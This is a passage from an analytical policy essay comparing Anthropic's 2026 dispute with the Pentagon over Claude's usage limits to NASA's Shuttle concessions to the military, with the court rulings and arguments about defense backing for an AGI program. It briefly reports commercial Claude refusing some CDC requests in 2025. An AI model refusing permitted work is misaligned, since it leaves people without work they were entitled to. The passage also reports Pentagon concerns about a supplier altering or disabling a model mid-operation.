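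American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

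In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

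Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal decision followed on March 3.

The Pentagon's case rested on who should control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them and said such decisions belonged to the president and the American people, not to unelected executives. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior mid-operation. He later said the company had wanted, at a December meeting, the military to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who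 had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, similarly argued that a critical supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). This is a serious concern for any commander who has to plan around a tool, whatever the supplier's reasons.

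Anthropic replied that its two limits reflected how Claude worked. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The company said it could not see how the military used Claude and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the operation Michael cited, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

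The two sides disagreed about whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from other companies' defense work. Neither disputed that the Pentagon could buy its own AI elsewhere.

### The August and September rulings

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California considered a law that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. On August 27 she ruled that the designation violated that law, that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first.

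Lin found the official reasons implausible. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month review and had recorded no supply chain concern before Hegseth's announcement. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It had also discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model. The morning after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The ruling still allowed the Pentagon to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

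On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation, made under a 2018 law with a broader definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic could not access an installed model, but it shaped each new version through training, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber."

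Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage." Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the company's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are partly compatible because they interpret different laws. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated for criticism, while the majority found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

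On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare on November 20, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases. Without a rehearing or an appeal to the Supreme Court, the exclusion under the 2018 law will stand.

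### Why Anthropic could refuse

An agency in NASA's position would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as NASA accepted the Air Force's in 1971. Anthropic needed the military much less than NASA had. Its agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, it had commercial customers, and the Pentagon valued its product, as Hegseth acknowledged.

The contrast with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, suggests that Anthropic's principles mattered as well as need. OpenAI also had a large commercial business, yet it announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Polonis writes that OpenAI then amended the deal to prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans. He considers this prohibition weaker than the guarantee Anthropic wanted, because it depends on intent. Anthropic told the Pentagon that removing the limits would contradict the purpose for which it was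 founded.

The head of a civilian agency may have equally firm principles but less freedom to act on them, because the president can usually dismiss that official or order the agency to cooperate. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, several complied within hours. A government AGI program would therefore find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military once the White House sided with it.

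The dispute also showed that a patron has more influence than its own purchases suggest if it can punish a sponsor for refusing. The Air Force threatened only to keep its satellites on other rockets, but in 2026 the Pentagon also tried to cut Anthropic off from other customers. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, reinstating all its measures would cost Anthropic between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. That would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its direct agreement with the Pentagon.

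In both cases, a senior Pentagon official seemed more flexible in private than the department was in its formal position. In October 1971, David Packard told NASA's administrator that the cross-range figure might be easy to change, and in March 2026, Michael thought a contract was close. Michael's email does not show which terms he would have accepted, but the two episodes suggest that a civilian sponsor should test how firm a patron's demands are before building anything to meet them.

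### Where the comparison fails

A study of earlier technologies by RAND, a research organization, concluded that none of them was a perfect guide to governing AI. The Shuttle is an especially imperfect guide because NASA could not build a different orbiter for each customer. If the military needed delta wings for a polar mission, scientists had to fly with them too. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a model and change the copy. Anthropic's Claude Gov had different safeguards from the commercial version, and the military could use it without Anthropic loosening the rules for everyone else.

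Adapted versions matter because commercial models can refuse government work. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for that work. Adapting a model was much easier than adapting an orbiter. Early decisions could also be less permanent, since developers train new models often, while NASA flew essentially the same Shuttle design for 30 years.

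Other parts of an AGI program are harder to copy than the models. Computers training a military version cannot train a civilian one at the same time. If the same researchers build both, the military's priorities may determine which problems they work on first. Security rules for the most capable model could also restrict everyone in the laboratory, including those working on civilian uses. The Shuttle comparison is therefore more useful for computers, staff and secrecy than for models.

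Unlike NASA, Anthropic also has commercial revenue, but a civilian AGI agency might not. The workshop's participants thought a consortium of private laboratories was the most likely form of government-led project, at 14 percent, compared with 4 percent for a government laboratory working alone. A consortium's members could keep selling their products and might be able to refuse military terms. A government laboratory funded only by Congress would be in much the same position as NASA.

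### The case for defense backing

Military support could still be worth the concessions it requires. Participants in the forecasting workshop thought that tight budgets made large appropriations for AI difficult, while competition with China might push the government to act. A program that helped the military would have a stronger claim on funding than one that promised only scientific benefits. Defense backing might also last, as it did for the Shuttle, whose budget the Pentagon helped protect in the late 1970s.

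Security is another argument for involving defense and intelligence agencies, which already know how to guard secrets and check the people who handle them. A civilian agency could build that expertise, but it would take time. Chessen and Martell, who opposed a secret military program, expected training a single model to cost as much as $100 billion by 2027 and wanted the government to help protect such models from theft.

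Anthropic's experience weakens the argument about stability. The company spent 18 months earning a top secret clearance, yet the government announced a permanent ban the day after the company refused new terms. Military support for the Shuttle lasted longer, partly because the NRO came to depend on the vehicle. An AGI program might also keep military support for longer if the military relied on its model, but the military would then suffer if the model failed or became unavailable.

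Military backing could also damage trust at home and abroad. Chessen and Martell argued that secret development would make Americans more suspicious of AI, and they blamed nuclear power's slow growth partly on its association with weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that other countries might see an American national project as an attempt to build powerful weapons. Soviet officials drew a similar conclusion about the Shuttle and built Buran in response. A military partner would make these fears harder to dispel, especially if its requirements were secret.

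A civilian agency could accept defense money and protection without repeating all of NASA's concessions. It could require the military to pay for its own version of the model and for any extra computers or secure buildings it needed. It could also ask for a minimum payment if the military left early. But these terms would work only if the agency could do without the military's support, or if the president backed the agency in the negotiation.
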